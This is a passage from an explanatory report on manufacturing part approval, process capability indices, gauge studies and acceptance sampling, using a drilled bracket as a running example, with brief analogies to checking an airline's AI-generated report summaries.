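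Pratt & Whitney sets the submission level by risk. At level 1, for the lowest risk, the supplier submits only the approval form. At level 3, the default, the supplier submits complete data for every element, and at level 5 Pratt & Whitney reviews all of that data at the factory.

The possible decisions are full approval, interim approval, deferral and rejection. The bracket with its hole 0.04 mm too far from the edge could get interim approval if the first article report records the failure and the supplier has a plan to fix it. Interim approval expires on a planned date, after which the supplier needs a new decision to keep shipping. A deferral lets the supplier ship before getting full or interim approval, but only in very limited circumstances and only if a first article report is available.

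Full approval still doesn't entitle the supplier to inspect less, because how much inspection the approval replaces is a separate decision. Pratt & Whitney has separate rules for sampling and notes that completing the capability study does not automatically give permission to sample. Until the bracket shop has that permission, it can't use the one-in-20 check as its only check on the hole.

### The German version

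The VDA first published its procedure in 1975. The seventh edition, dated January 2026, came out as a "yellow volume". *Current Yellow Volumes*, from the VDA's quality management centre (VDA QMC), defines this as a draft that industry can comment on for three months. On 3 June, VDA QMC (2026) listed the final version as approved and expected to publish it in August 2026. The final text may differ in detail from the public draft.

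The sixth edition had already moved away from the AIAG's approach by abolishing submission levels and putting more emphasis on the supplier's own responsibility, as VDA's *Production process and product approval (PPA)* (2020) describes. The seventh edition also ties the amount of evidence to the product's risk. Supplier and customer agree on which items the bracket needs and which of those the customer will see. This should reduce paperwork for low-risk parts and leave more time for high-risk ones.

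The production conditions are less flexible. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the sample parts must come from the series production site and its series equipment. Process approval also requires series tools, qualified staff, the planned sequence of steps and the required capacity. To prove capacity, the supplier makes the agreed number of good parts in the agreed time, in a test that accounts for factors such as shift changes, breaks, set-up times and the planned scrap rate. VDA's comparison of the two schemes lists no direct AIAG equivalent for this proof of capacity. A second factory, or different equipment in the same one, normally needs its own approval.

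The airline's AI system would be working under the equivalent of series conditions if it summarised an ordinary month's reports with the same model version, instructions and software that it will use afterwards. Summaries of reports that the vendor picked for a demonstration would be more like prototypes.

The sixth edition also abolished conditional approval, so the customer either grants the PPA or doesn't. Under the draft, though, the customer can still grant it when a requirement isn't met, accepting the deviation only for a limited time or quantity. The supplier then fixes the problem and submits updated documents. For example, a carmaker could accept the first 2,000 brackets with the hole at 15.14 mm. An American customer would probably call that interim approval.

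The draft also covers cases like the order for a single bracket. It counts one-off production and some spare parts as "small series", for which the customer and supplier agree the requirements case by case. If there are too few parts to judge the process statistically through a capability study of an agreed characteristic, the supplier inspects that characteristic on every part.

### Relying on a self-assessment

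Under the draft, the supplier evaluates every item of evidence the agreement covers, and the customer individually evaluates only those the supplier submits. The supplier always submits the overall report, data on materials, evidence of legal compliance and a history of changes to the part and process. The two sides negotiate over most other items, including dimensions, material tests and capacity. For the design FMEA, process FMEA and control plan, the supplier submits only its self-assessment and a reference to each document. A customer could therefore approve the bracket without receiving any measurements of the hole or any part of the failure analysis.

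When the customer reads that the control plan meets the requirements, it relies partly on being able to check. The supplier has to create and keep the evidence even if the customer waives submission, and the customer can ask to see it. The customer may also have sample parts to measure. A certificate under IATF 16949 offers some reassurance about the supplier's quality system, though the auditors may not have looked at this bracket. Beyond that, the customer has to trust the supplier's competence and honesty. A good delivery record can support that trust, but the supplier has an interest in a favourable answer because it wants to start delivering.

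These safeguards work better against a supplier that is tempted to hide a problem than against one that doesn't know it has one. Suppose the drawing gives the distance from the hole to the machined edge of the bracket, and the shop's engineer takes it to mean the opposite edge. The shop sets up the machine and measures the brackets that way, and sincerely reports that they meet the requirement. Someone at the customer who compared the measurement report with the drawing might see the mistake in a minute. Half the stated purpose of PPAP is to find out whether the supplier has understood the requirements. A self-assessment is weak evidence of this because the supplier uses the same understanding to make the part and to check it, like an operator who checks a hole with the same badly calibrated probe that positioned it.

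Reliance also builds up along the supply chain. The heat treater may assess itself for the bracket shop, the bracket shop may do the same for the company that assembles the pipes, and that company may do the same for the carmaker. Each customer bases its decision on the approvals below it. The carmaker may know the bracket only as a part number marked "granted" in a list.

However, an engineer who receives complete packages for several hundred parts may read few of them carefully, and submitting a failure analysis doesn't help if nobody reads it. If self-assessment for the cup holder frees a day to study the brake parts, the VDA's approach could well catch more of the serious mistakes than uniform submission would. This depends on the customer and supplier judging the risk correctly before they see most of the evidence. The AIAG's lowest submission level and Pratt & Whitney's level 1 rely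 on a similar judgment, since the customer gets little more than a signed form. The VDA's draft differs in making this the norm for the failure analysis and control plan, the documents that explain why checking only some of the parts should be enough.

The German and American schemes may eventually merge. A supplier can already use PPAP results in a PPA. The VDA discussed harmonising the two while preparing the seventh edition, and it describes the German car industry as open to a common international standard in the long term. The VDA and the AIAG already have joint handbooks on FMEA (2019) and statistical process control (2026), which are listed in *PDF Download Service für Lizenznehmer*, a page of the VDA's web shop. For those handbooks the two organisations only had to agree on how to carry out an analysis, but for a joint approval procedure they would also have to agree on whether the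 customer reads it.

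## Process capability and what a sample can prove about it

The capability study compares the variation between parts with the tolerance. It is the closest thing in the car and aerospace approval packages to a forecast about unmeasured parts, but the forecast is useful only if the process is stable.

### Stability and the control chart

A stable process keeps the same average and spread from week to week, and engineers test for this with Shewhart's control chart.

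Suppose the bracket shop measures the hole in four consecutive brackets every hour. For each group of four, called a subgroup, it plots the average diameter on one chart and the range from smallest to largest on another. After 25 or so subgroups, it can calculate limits for the averages, usually three standard deviations either side of the overall average. If individual holes average 10.01 mm with a standard deviation of 0.010 mm, averages of four have a standard deviation of 0.005 mm, so their limits are 9.995 and 10.025 mm. A subgroup that averages 10.03 mm is a warning even if all four holes are within tolerance, because the limits are calculated from the measurements and don't depend on the tolerance.

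*Understanding Process Capability Indices*, by Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, calls a process stable if every point on both charts lies inside the limits and the points show no apparent pattern. Even in a stable process, about one subgroup in 370 falls outside the limits by chance, and a real change can go unnoticed for a while. If the average hole grew from 10.01 to 10.02 mm, each new subgroup would have about a 16% chance of crossing the upper limit. The shop would wait about six hours on average for a signal, while producing some 40 times as many oversize holes as before.

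A shop can also make its control chart less sensitive by recalculating the limits as new data arrive. Schaeffers (2026) points out in *Beyond the Statistics* that when a process drifts slowly, the limits drift with it. Schaeffers, who works for the control chart software company Datalyzer, prefers fixed limits from a known stable period for critical characteristics.

Practitioners disagree about how long processes stay stable. Schaeffers mentions a semiconductor maker with 60,000 control charts, almost all of them in control. Bev Daniels, who ran control chart programmes for decades, replied under the same article that processes "simply don't stay stable for long". These are anecdotes from different industries, and both may be accurate. A shop with processes like those Daniels describes can't rely for long on a capability study done at approval unless it keeps charting.

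### Fitting the spread into the tolerance

*What is Process Capability?*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two usual formulas. In them, USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits (here 10.05 and 9.95 mm), μ is the process average, and σ is the process standard deviation.

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ

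Cp divides the width of the tolerance by the width of the process, taken as six standard deviations. It ignores where the process is centred, so a drill that made every hole 1 mm too large could still have an excellent Cp. Cpk divides the distance from the process average to the nearer tolerance limit by three standard deviations.

The bracket's holes average 10.01 mm in diameter with a standard deviation of 0.010 mm, so Cp is 0.10 / 0.06, or 1.67. The average is 0.04 mm from the upper limit and 0.06 mm from the lower limit, so Cpk is 0.04 / 0.03, or 1.33. If the diameters follow a normal distribution, about 32 holes per million will be too large and practically none too small.

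Adjusting the machine so that the average hole measures 10.00 mm would raise Cpk to 1.67 and cut defects to about 0.6 per million. Comparing the two indices is useful because a Cp well above Cpk means the shop can gain a lot by re-centring the process, which is usually cheaper than buying a more precise machine. Processes with the same Cpk can still have different defect rates. A centred process with a Cpk of 1.33 makes about 64 bad parts per million, twice as many as the off-centre bracket process, because its parts can fall outside either tolerance limit.

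Ppk has the same formula as Cpk but a different estimate of the standard deviation. In the convention that Steiner and colleagues describe, Cpk uses only the variation within subgroups, whereas Ppk uses the variation among all the measurements together. (NIST uses the overall standard deviation and still writes Cpk, which gives an idea of how consistently people use these names.)

In Steiner and colleagues' example, a supplier made 300 output shafts for a part approval and measured the first four in every batch of twelve, giving 25 subgroups. One subgroup's average lay well outside the control limits. Cpk was 1.71 and Ppk was 1.32, which, with a normal distribution, correspond to about 0.2 and 50 defective shafts per million, respectively. They then altered a few subgroups so that the chart looked stable. Ppk rose to 1.48, but Cpk stayed at 1.71 because shifting a whole subgroup doesn't change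 the variation inside it. They conclude that customers should always ask for Ppk, since a customer receives all the variation, whatever its source.

### Thirty parts or three hundred

The shop doesn't know the true average and standard deviation. It estimates them from a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different Cpk. NIST gives a commonly used approximation for the 95% interval around a Cpk measured on n parts:

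Cpk ± 1.96 × √( 1/(9n) + Cpk² / (2(n − 1)) )

As Quality Magazine explains, 95% of the intervals calculated from such samples will include the true Cpk. For a measured Cpk of 1.33, the formula gives the following, with the defect rates again assuming a normal distribution and one limit much nearer than the other:

| Parts measured | 95% interval for Cpk | Defects per million at the low end | Defects per million at the high end |
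|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.93 to 1.73 | 2,600 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.97 to 1.69 | 1,800 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.13 to 1.53 | 350 | 2 |
| 300 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 130 | 8 |

A carmaker that orders 200,000 brackets after a 30-part study might get anywhere from zero to about 360 bad holes. A 300-part study narrows that range to about 2 to 25, a much better forecast but still a loose one. NIST considers the approximation valid from 25 parts but says capability studies generally need at least 100, and Steiner and colleagues also recommend a minimum of 100.

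The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the process is stable, the measurements are independent and the distribution is normal. The last assumption matters a lot because the shop gets the figure of 32 per million by extending the bell curve into a region where it has no data. The largest of 300 holes from this process would probably measure about 10.04 mm, so the shop would have no observations near the limit of 10.05 mm.

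### What customers accept

The part approval manuals set thresholds for the index. Steiner and colleagues quote the 1995 edition of the PPAP manual, which uses Ppk for the initial study. If Ppk is above 1.67, the process probably meets the requirements and the supplier can follow its approved control plan. If it is between 1.33 and 1.67, the supplier can start production after approval but must pay extra attention to the characteristic until its ongoing Cpk reaches 1.33. If it is below 1.33, the supplier must improve the process and will normally have to inspect or test more in the meantime.

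On an advice site for quality managers, İnceli (2020) gives the same cut-offs for the current fourth edition, with slightly different wording. A result in the middle band may be acceptable, and the supplier has to contact the customer about any result at or below 1.67. A forum post by vasileDR places the 1.67 criterion in clause 2.2.11.3. The individual customer's requirements come first.

Pratt & Whitney has lower thresholds, and it doesn't want a capability index until the gauges have passed a measurement study and the process has proved stable.

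| Type of characteristic | Full approval | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Key characteristic from the design | Index above 1.33 | Interim approval, with a search for the root cause, corrective action and a plan that the customer approves |
| Key characteristic of the process | Index above 1.00 | The supplier judges acceptability by its own requirements if it defined the characteristic itself |
| Pass/fail characteristic | 45 good results in a row | Interim approval if the yield is below 90% |

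An unstable process or too small a sample also leads to interim approval. If current technology can't meet the criteria, or can meet them only at a prohibitive price, the supplier can ask for an exception.

The higher PPAP threshold works as a margin for sampling error, whether or not that was the intent. If about 50 parts give a measured index of 1.67, the low end of the interval is 1.33, the manual's long-run target. A Pratt & Whitney supplier who barely clears 1.33 on the minimum of 25 parts has no such margin, since the true value could be 0.93. Pratt & Whitney partly makes up for this by recommending a second check after 100 to 200 measurements from at least two production lots, covering several material batches and set-ups. If Cpk and Ppk are then close together and both at least 1.33, the early result has held up.

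### Skew, wear and mixed sources

Steiner and colleagues draw a normal process and a skewed one with the same average and standard deviation. Their indices are identical, but the skewed process makes more bad parts. Suppose the bracket's drill never cuts a hole smaller than 10.00 mm, usually cuts one slightly larger, and occasionally wobbles and cuts one much larger. An exponential distribution that starts at 10.00 mm and averages 10.01 mm describes this. Its standard deviation is again 0.010 mm and its Cpk is again 1.33, but about 6,700 holes per million exceed 10.05 mm, roughly 200 times as many as under the normal distribution.

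NIST's remedies include transforming the data until they look normal and using percentiles instead of standard deviations. The percentile formulas don't always agree. One that NIST lists divides by half the distance between the extreme percentiles. It would give this drill an index of 1.30, because the short lower tail makes up for the long upper one. Another formula treats each side separately and uses slightly less extreme percentiles. It gives 0.94, which far better describes a process that spoils one hole in 150. The shop would also struggle to find the percentiles. Only about one hole in 740 lies above the 99.865th percentile, so a 300-part sample probably contains none, and the shop has to fit a curve and assume the curve's tail is accurate.

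Tool wear is a different problem because it changes the process during production. In another example from Steiner and colleagues, a tool cuts well when new but produces parts outside the limits just before each replacement. Someone who samples the first five parts after every tool change will get a stable control chart and a high index. In the bracket example, if a fresh drill makes holes averaging 10.01 mm and the average grows by 0.0001 mm per hole, the growth over 25 consecutive brackets is almost invisible, and Cpk comes out near 1.3. By hole 400, when the shop changes the drill, the average is 10.05 mm and half the holes drilled at that point are too large.

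The opposite mistake is to reject every process in which a tool wears. If the shop changed the drill after 100 holes, the control chart would still show the diameter rising and dropping back, but very few holes would be bad. Steiner and colleagues think this may be what the 1995 car industry rules meant by a "chronically unstable" process with a predictable pattern. The rules required a Ppk of at least 1.67 for such processes. In either case, sampling has to cover at least one whole tool cycle.

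Mixing parts from several sources can make a process look worse or better than it is. Suppose a moulder makes a plastic version of the bracket in a two-cavity mould, which produces two brackets per shot. One cavity averages 9.98 mm and the other 10.02 mm, each with a standard deviation of 0.005 mm. Both cavities are excellent, because each average is six standard deviations from its nearer limit. But the pooled measurements have a standard deviation of about 0.021 mm and a Cpk of 0.81, which is low enough to reject the process.

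Suppose eight cavities each have a standard deviation of 0.006 mm, with seven centred at 10.00 mm and one at 10.04 mm. The pooled Cpk is 1.03, which on a normal curve would mean about one bad bracket in 1,000. The real rate is one in 170, and all the bad brackets come from the off-centre cavity, where nearly 5% of the output is bad. The moulder needs a chart and an index for each cavity, because an overall figure would hide which one needs correcting.

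Pass/fail characteristics have no spread to compare with the tolerance. If the shop checks the hole with a plug gauge, it can count failures but can't calculate Cpk. Pratt & Whitney's rule of 45 good results in a row is much weaker evidence than an index above 1.33, since a process that spoiled one part in 100 would pass it about 64% of the time. Most of the airline's requirements for its AI summaries are also pass/fail. A summary either includes the cracked fitting or leaves it out, and a correct summary doesn't show how close the system came to omitting it.

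### The gauge is part of the result

Variation in measurements comes partly from the parts and partly from the measuring, and measurement system analysis separates the two. *AIAG–VDA Convergence* (Lay, 2025) describes the most common study, in which three operators each measure ten parts three times, giving 90 readings. Repeatability is the variation when one operator measures the same part several times, such as readings of 10.010, 10.012 and 10.009 mm on one bracket. Reproducibility is the variation between operators, as when a colleague's readings on the same brackets are consistently 0.004 mm higher. The usual target is for the two together to account for less than 10% of the variation. Car suppliers often fall short on this requirement, which ranks fourth among major nonconformities in IATF 16949 audits.

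Random gauge error makes a process look worse than it is, because the gauge's variance is added to the process's own. If the gauge scatters as much as the drill does, with a standard deviation of 0.010 mm, the measured standard deviation rises to 0.014 mm and the bracket's Cpk falls from 1.33 to 0.94. Even a gauge that only just meets Pratt & Whitney's limit, with a scatter of 20% of the tolerance, lowers the Cpk to about 1.26. The supplier may then buy a better drill when it needed a better gauge. Random gauge error also widens the limits on a control chart and makes real changes harder to see.

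Other gauge faults make the process look more capable than it is, which is worse for the customer. A gauge that reads 0.01 mm too low would show the average hole as 10.00 mm and raise the bracket's Cpk to 1.67. One that displays only tenths of a millimetre would show 10.0 for every good bracket, so the standard deviation would be zero and the Cpk infinite. The 90-reading study wouldn't detect the 0.01 mm error, because all three operators would be wrong by the same amount. The AIAG's handbook covers this kind of error, called bias, separately but, as Lay complains, doesn't combine everything into one figure for a decision.

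The VDA's method does combine them. It adds up the uncertainty from the instrument and its calibration, which can be at most 15% of the tolerance, and then adds the uncertainty from operators, parts and surroundings, for a total of at most 30%. An engineer can run the calculation backwards to find the smallest tolerance that a measuring process can be used to check. With a total uncertainty of 0.04 mm, that is about 0.13 mm, so the shop would know before production that it couldn't use this process to check the bracket's 0.10 mm tolerance.

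### A number in place of a definition

Baudin (2023) objects that the profession never says what process capability is. He notes that NIST explains it only as a comparison "by using capability indices", so the concept doesn't exist apart from its formulas. The American Society for Quality's glossary does define it, as the inherent variability of a process, but then lists indices that also depend on the tolerance. If the designer relaxed the bracket's tolerance from 0.05 to 0.08 mm either way, Cpk would rise from 1.33 to 2.33 even though the drilling would vary as much as before.

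The criticism is fair as far as the definitions go. Pratt & Whitney's definition is better because it starts from the ability to meet a requirement consistently and mentions the index only as a common way of expressing it. On that definition, the index ought to change with the tolerance, because a customer wants to know how many brackets will be bad, and fewer are bad when the tolerance is looser. An engineer who wants to know whether the drill has improved should look at the standard deviation.

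But a definition doesn't help with the skewed drill or the eight cavities, because there one number has replaced the data. Steiner and colleagues would keep the number and require the supplier to send more with it. Their minimum report is a control chart to show stability, a histogram to show the shape of the distribution, and Ppk, based on at least 100 measurements spread over the reporting period. Such a report would reveal most of the failures above, though not a biased gauge. The histogram would probably show the skewed tail, and the chart would show wear if the samples covered the tool cycle.

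### The joint manual of 2026

The AIAG and the VDA published their joint manual on statistical process control (SPC) on 1 July 2026. According to AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026), it covers both approving and monitoring processes. One aim is to give a common vocabulary to suppliers that had to satisfy both German and American customers.

The main change for capability studies is in when a supplier may use each index. *From Theory to Shop Floor* (2025), by Plexus International, a training firm that worked with the AIAG on the update, lists three situations: the short-term performance of a machine, the preliminary performance of a process in early production, and the long-term capability of a stable process. The certification body DQS describes a strict rule that Cp and Cpk apply only to stable processes. A supplier whose chart shows a special cause, a specific disturbance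 beyond the ordinary scatter, must report Pp and Ppk instead. Under this rule, the maker of the output shafts would have to report its Ppk of 1.32 instead of its Cpk of 1.71.

*A First Look at the AIAGVDA SPC Manual* (Vandenbemden, 2026) reports that the February draft used Pp and Ppk for both machines and processes, whereas DQS describes separate machine indices, Pm and Pmk, in the published version. DQS also mentions a new index, Cw, for variation within subgroups. For data that aren't normally distributed, the manual includes the percentile method and additional control charts, and DQS reports that the manual no longer requires suppliers to transform such data first.

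DQS counts 133 uses of "shall" or "must" in the new manual, against 51 in the old American one, and describes fixed minimum values for the indices. VDA (2026) calls the manual "non-mandatory" and intends it as guidance. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but in practice whether a supplier has to follow the manual will depend on its customer. DQS itself says that a certified supplier has to if its customer's requirements call for it, and expects quite a few carmakers to require it within a two-year transition.

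The manual also lets a company choose the width of its control limits. Traditional limits contain 99.73% of the subgroups from a stable process. For the bracket shop, 99% limits would detect the shift from 10.01 to 10.02 mm after three or four subgroups on average instead of six, but would raise a false alarm once in 100 subgroups. With 99.99% limits, false alarms would almost disappear, but the shop would need about 34 subgroups to detect the shift. Schaeffers suggests keeping 99.73% unless there is an engineering reason to change it. To reduce alarms, he prefers not to interrupt operators when a process has a very high Ppk, because a small shift is then unlikely to produce a bad part.

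In a comment on the article, Donald Wheeler, who has written extensively on control charts, accused the manual of using process control as an alternative to inspection. He said Shewhart meant his charts to help people find the causes of change and remove them, which would improve the process and so reduce inspection. Schaeffers agreed about the purpose but replied that no operator can investigate every signal from 60,000 charts.

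## The inspection that continues after approval

Approval lets a supplier apply for less inspection, though the reduction is often smaller than "approval" suggests. RTX's *Supplier Sampling Requirements (ASQR-20.1)* (2024) sets the sampling rules for suppliers to Pratt & Whitney, which RTX owns. By default, a supplier must inspect every characteristic on every part. It may check fewer parts only after its first article inspection has been accepted, and only for characteristics that qualify. To use ordinary lot sampling, it must also have made at least 25 good parts in a row, across several set-ups, shifts and operators.

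The control plan, which the shop drew up from its failure analysis, lists the checks that remain and how often to do them. These vary a lot between characteristics. For a lot of 1,000 brackets with no critical characteristics, the RTX rules work out roughly as follows:

| Characteristic | Brackets checked | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hole diameter | 47 | Tight tolerance |
| Distance from hole to edge | 19 | Minor characteristic, wider tolerance |
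| Coating thickness | 47 | Result of a special process |
| Hardness | 19 | Only a minimum value, and the heat treater documents its batches |
| Breaking load, if the drawing gives one | 3 | The test destroys the bracket |
| Part marking, damage, look of the coating | 1,000 | Visual check |

An operator plots hole diameters on a control chart to keep the drill on target. In acceptance sampling, an inspector uses measurements to decide whether a finished lot may ship.

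### Accepting a lot on a sample

A lot is a group of parts that the maker accepts or rejects together. *Attribute Sampling Plans* uses two numbers to describe a plan for pass/fail characteristics. The sample size, n, is how many parts the inspector checks, and the acceptance number, c, is the most bad parts the sample can contain for the lot to pass.

Suppose the shop checks 50 brackets and allows no bad ones. If a fraction p of the brackets is bad, each sampled bracket is good with probability 1 − p, so the lot passes with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. For plans that allow some bad parts, NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the general formula, which adds up the chances of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c bad parts:

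P(accept) = Σ n! / (d!(n − d)!) × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed from d = 0 to d = c

Plotting this probability against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table shows points on the curves for three plans. The second plan is NIST's example.

| Bad parts in the lot | 50 checked, none bad allowed | 52 checked, up to 3 bad allowed | 134 checked, up to 3 bad allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
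| 1% | 61% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 2% | 36% | 98% | 72% |
| 5% | 8% | 74% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 22% | under 0.1% |

The first plan protects the customer fairly well from lots that are 5% bad. It passes about 61% of lots that are 1% bad and rejects the other 39%, which is hard on a supplier whose customer would have been content with 1%. Allowing three bad parts fixes that problem but lets through most of the 5% lots. To tell 1% from 5% reliably, the shop has to check 134 brackets, nearly three times as many.

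Lot size matters much less than people tend to expect. The 50-bracket plan has a 59% chance of accepting a lot of 500 brackets with five bad ones, and a 61% chance of accepting a very large lot with the same share of bad ones. A rule such as "check 10%" therefore protects large lots far better than small ones. If 5% of the brackets are bad, a lot of 100 would pass about 58% of the time and a lot of 1,000 less than 1% of the time. RTX's sample sizes for the hole rise only from 47 to 119 as the lot grows from 1,000 to 200,000 brackets.

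The formula assumes that the inspector picks the sample at random, which RTX requires. The one-in-20 check in the bracket's control plan also yields 50 brackets from a lot of 1,000, but if the machine uses four clamps in turn, every twentieth bracket comes from the same clamp, and the shop might never measure a bracket from the other three.

When a lot fails, the supplier inspects every part in it for the characteristic that failed. NIST shows how to calculate the average quality that results if the supplier also replaces the bad parts. Very good lots pass with few bad parts, and very bad lots nearly always fail and get fully inspected, so the worst average comes from lots in between. For the 50-bracket plan, the worst average is about 0.7% bad parts, which occurs when incoming lots are 2% bad.

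Sampling can separate good lots from bad ones only if the lots differ. If the drill always spoils 1% of brackets at random, lots pass or fail by chance, and the lots that pass are no better than the unchecked part of the lots that fail. In that case, the shop would gain more by fixing the drill than by sampling.

### What a clean record can prove

The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate after a run without failures. If each of n brackets is bad with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

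(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

The limit is about 6% after 50 good brackets, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. A shop would need three million good parts in a row to show in this way that its process makes at most one bad part in a million. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the shop can't tell that from the record alone. One failure among the n parts raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

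By this measure, the 25 good parts that RTX requires before sampling are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. Any further confidence has to come from the supplier's other evidence and the sample from each later lot.

The limit also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad part. If inspectors miss 15% of bad parts, as they did in the Sandia experiment, the limit rises to about 3.5/n. The limit fails if the trials aren't independent. Fifty consecutive brackets drilled with a new drill are closer to one trial of a new drill than to 50 trials of the process. By the same arithmetic, if the airline's staff read 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no errors, up to 1% of summaries could still be bad, which is 100 a month, and more if the readers miss some.

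### Checking that follows the record

A series of samples is much stronger evidence than a single sample. A supplier whose lots are all 1% bad has a 61% chance of getting any one lot past the 50-bracket plan, but less than a 1% chance of getting ten through in a row. The main sampling standards therefore make the amount of checking depend on earlier results.

ISO (2026) published the third edition of the international standard, ISO 2859-1, in January. Quality Magazine expects ASQ to revise the American counterpart, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, now that the ISO edition is out. Customer and supplier first agree on an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst average rate of bad parts that the customer will tolerate over a continuing series of lots. Inspection starts at the normal level. If results stay good, the supplier can move to reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples. If results get worse, it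 moves to tightened inspection, which makes it harder for lots to pass, and sampling stops if quality deteriorates too far.

The new edition adds skip-lot sampling, in which some lots ship without any sample. According to BSI's *BS ISO 2859-1* (2026), it also adds requirements the producer and the product must meet first. ISO says the whole system is meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer, because rejected lots are expensive and embarrassing. The system also limits the customer's risk of accepting an occasional poor lot.

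RTX expects every part it buys to conform, and explicitly says that an AQL of 0.65% does not allow a supplier to ship 0.65% bad parts. Even when a supplier uses Z1.4, RTX accepts a lot only if the sample contains no bad parts.

RTX's plan for parts that arrive in a continuous stream shows the switching in numbers. For a characteristic such as the bracket's hole, the supplier goes through these stages:

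| Stage | Share of parts checked | Good checks needed to move on | Parts made during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All | 269 | 269 |
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 269 | 807 |
| 2 | 1 in 9 | 269 | 2,421 |
| 3 | 1 in 27 | 269 | 7,263 |
| 4 | 1 in 81 | – | – |

One bad part sends the supplier back to the start. A supplier that spoils 1% of its brackets would get through the first stage in about 7% of attempts, and one that spoils 0.1% would get through in about 76%. By the time a supplier is checking one part in 81, it has made 10,760 parts and checked 1,076 of them without finding a bad one.

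When a check fails, the supplier also has to inspect the parts it skipped since the last good check, as in the bracket's reaction plan. But an intermittent fault can let many bad parts ship before a check fails. If a loose clamp starts spoiling one bracket in ten while the shop is checking one in 81, the shop will on average get nine good results before a bad one. Each good result releases the 80 unchecked brackets before it, so about 70 bad brackets will have shipped, and the rule doesn't require the shop to look for them.

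Measurements allow smaller samples than pass/fail results do. Under another RTX plan, for characteristics with a Ppk of at least 1.33 and normally distributed results, the supplier measures five parts from a lot of up to 2,500. All five must be within tolerance, their average must lie in the middle half of the tolerance range, and the Ppk of the last 25 parts must be at least 1.00. With a plug gauge, which gives only pass/fail results, the shop might have to check 53 holes from the same lot. The smaller sample relies on normally distributed results, so it would be unsafe for the skewed drill from the capability study. The supplier also loses permission to use the plan after three Ppk results in a row below 1.33. A process whose true Ppk is exactly 1.33 would get a result below that about half the time, so it would probably lose permission before long.

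For moulded parts, RTX bases how often parts are checked on how much of the tolerance the mould has used up. The moulder of the plastic bracket would check one part in 50 while the dimension stays within 75% of the tolerance, one in 25 within 85%, one in 10 within 95%, and every part beyond that. This is more cautious than waiting for a bad part, because inspection increases while all the parts are still good.

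Suppliers also get these rules wrong. Pratt & Whitney's *Supplier Quality Communication* (2023), a notice to suppliers of its Polish plant, followed cases in which bad parts reached customers because suppliers misapplied sampling and mishandled nonconforming product.

### When every part is still checked

Safety is the most common reason to keep checking every part. General Dynamics OTS's *Q716 Sampling Procedures* (2020), a contract clause from a defence manufacturer, lets suppliers sample major and minor characteristics but requires them to inspect special, safety and critical ones on every part unless the technical data specify otherwise. RTX has a similar rule and also requires flow, leak and electrical tests on every part where those requirements apply. Carmakers often do such tests at the end of the production line, when the product is complete enough to run.

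Some faults are also too isolated for sampling to find reliably. RTX forbids sampling in non-destructive tests, such as X-rays, when the aim is to find isolated defects. If one bracket in a lot of 1,000 is cracked, a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of missing it, and inspecting the 50 good brackets would not reveal the crack.

A supplier can sometimes switch from inspecting every part to inspecting a sample, even for a demanding characteristic. RTX normally wants the minimum wall thickness of every turbine blade checked by ultrasound. A supplier to Pratt & Whitney's American business can apply to sample instead once it has produced 4,600 consecutive blades without a nonconformance, completed three capability studies, and shown a Ppk of at least 1.33 at each point on the wall. By the 3/n rule, 4,600 good blades put an upper limit of about one in 1,500 on the failure rate. That is far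 more evidence than the 25 parts that suffice for an ordinary dimension.

The supplier can also lose the right to inspect only a sample of its parts. If it ships bad parts and then corrects the cause, RTX's *Aerospace Supplier Quality Requirements (ASQR-01)* (2025) calls for an extra, independent measurement of the affected characteristic on every part in at least the next three lots.

Sampling offers little benefit in small runs, and for these the draft PPA volume, VDA's *Quality Assurance of Supplies* (2026), calls for full inspection of the agreed characteristics. RTX's sampling table gives much the same result. For the bracket's hole, the supplier checks every part in lots of up to 15, and 20 parts in lots of 16 to 50.

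RTX lets suppliers pool identical features, which helps with small lots. The bracket has four identical rivet holes, so a lot of 50 brackets contains 200 holes. The shop can treat these as one lot and check 29 holes, one on each of 29 brackets. Suppliers can pool holes to check their size but not their position. They can't pool hand-drilled holes or welds, because these depend on the operator. Holes that look identical on the drawing can be pooled only if the same process makes them.

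### When inspection can't settle the matter

Testing the breaking load of three brackets from a lot of 1,000 gives little assurance, because all three would pass one time in eight even if half the lot were too weak. Most of the assurance has to come from the process. RTX therefore allows destructive sampling only when there is no other practicable way to check the characteristic, and asks for process controls, a control plan and evidence that the process makes conforming parts.

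This is the normal situation for special processes such as heat treatment. The bracket's hardness is a useful sign of its strength, but a good reading at one point doesn't prove that the whole part was heated and cooled correctly. Even this partial check depends on knowledge of the process. RTX lets the shop test the hardness of only a sample of brackets if there is evidence that they went through the furnace in defined batches. Otherwise, the shop has to test every bracket.

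Aerospace customers rely heavily on Nadcap, an industry programme that accredits suppliers of special processes. RTX requires Nadcap accreditation from companies that supply only heat treatment, welding, coatings, chemical processing, non-destructive testing, or certain machining and surface treatments. The bracket's outside heat treater and anodiser would both need it. Companies that design and make their own products may use unaccredited special process suppliers, but must then keep a list of qualified suppliers and oversee them, for example through on-site audits and periodic product tests.

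Non-destructive testing is on that list, even though it is a form of inspection, because it needs qualification of its own. If an X-ray misses a crack, the bracket looks exactly like a sound one, so the customer has to trust the method, the equipment and the person reading the image.

Accreditation covers a supplier's ability to run a type of process. The customer also needs to know that the supplier ran it correctly on these brackets, and three kinds of evidence help show that.

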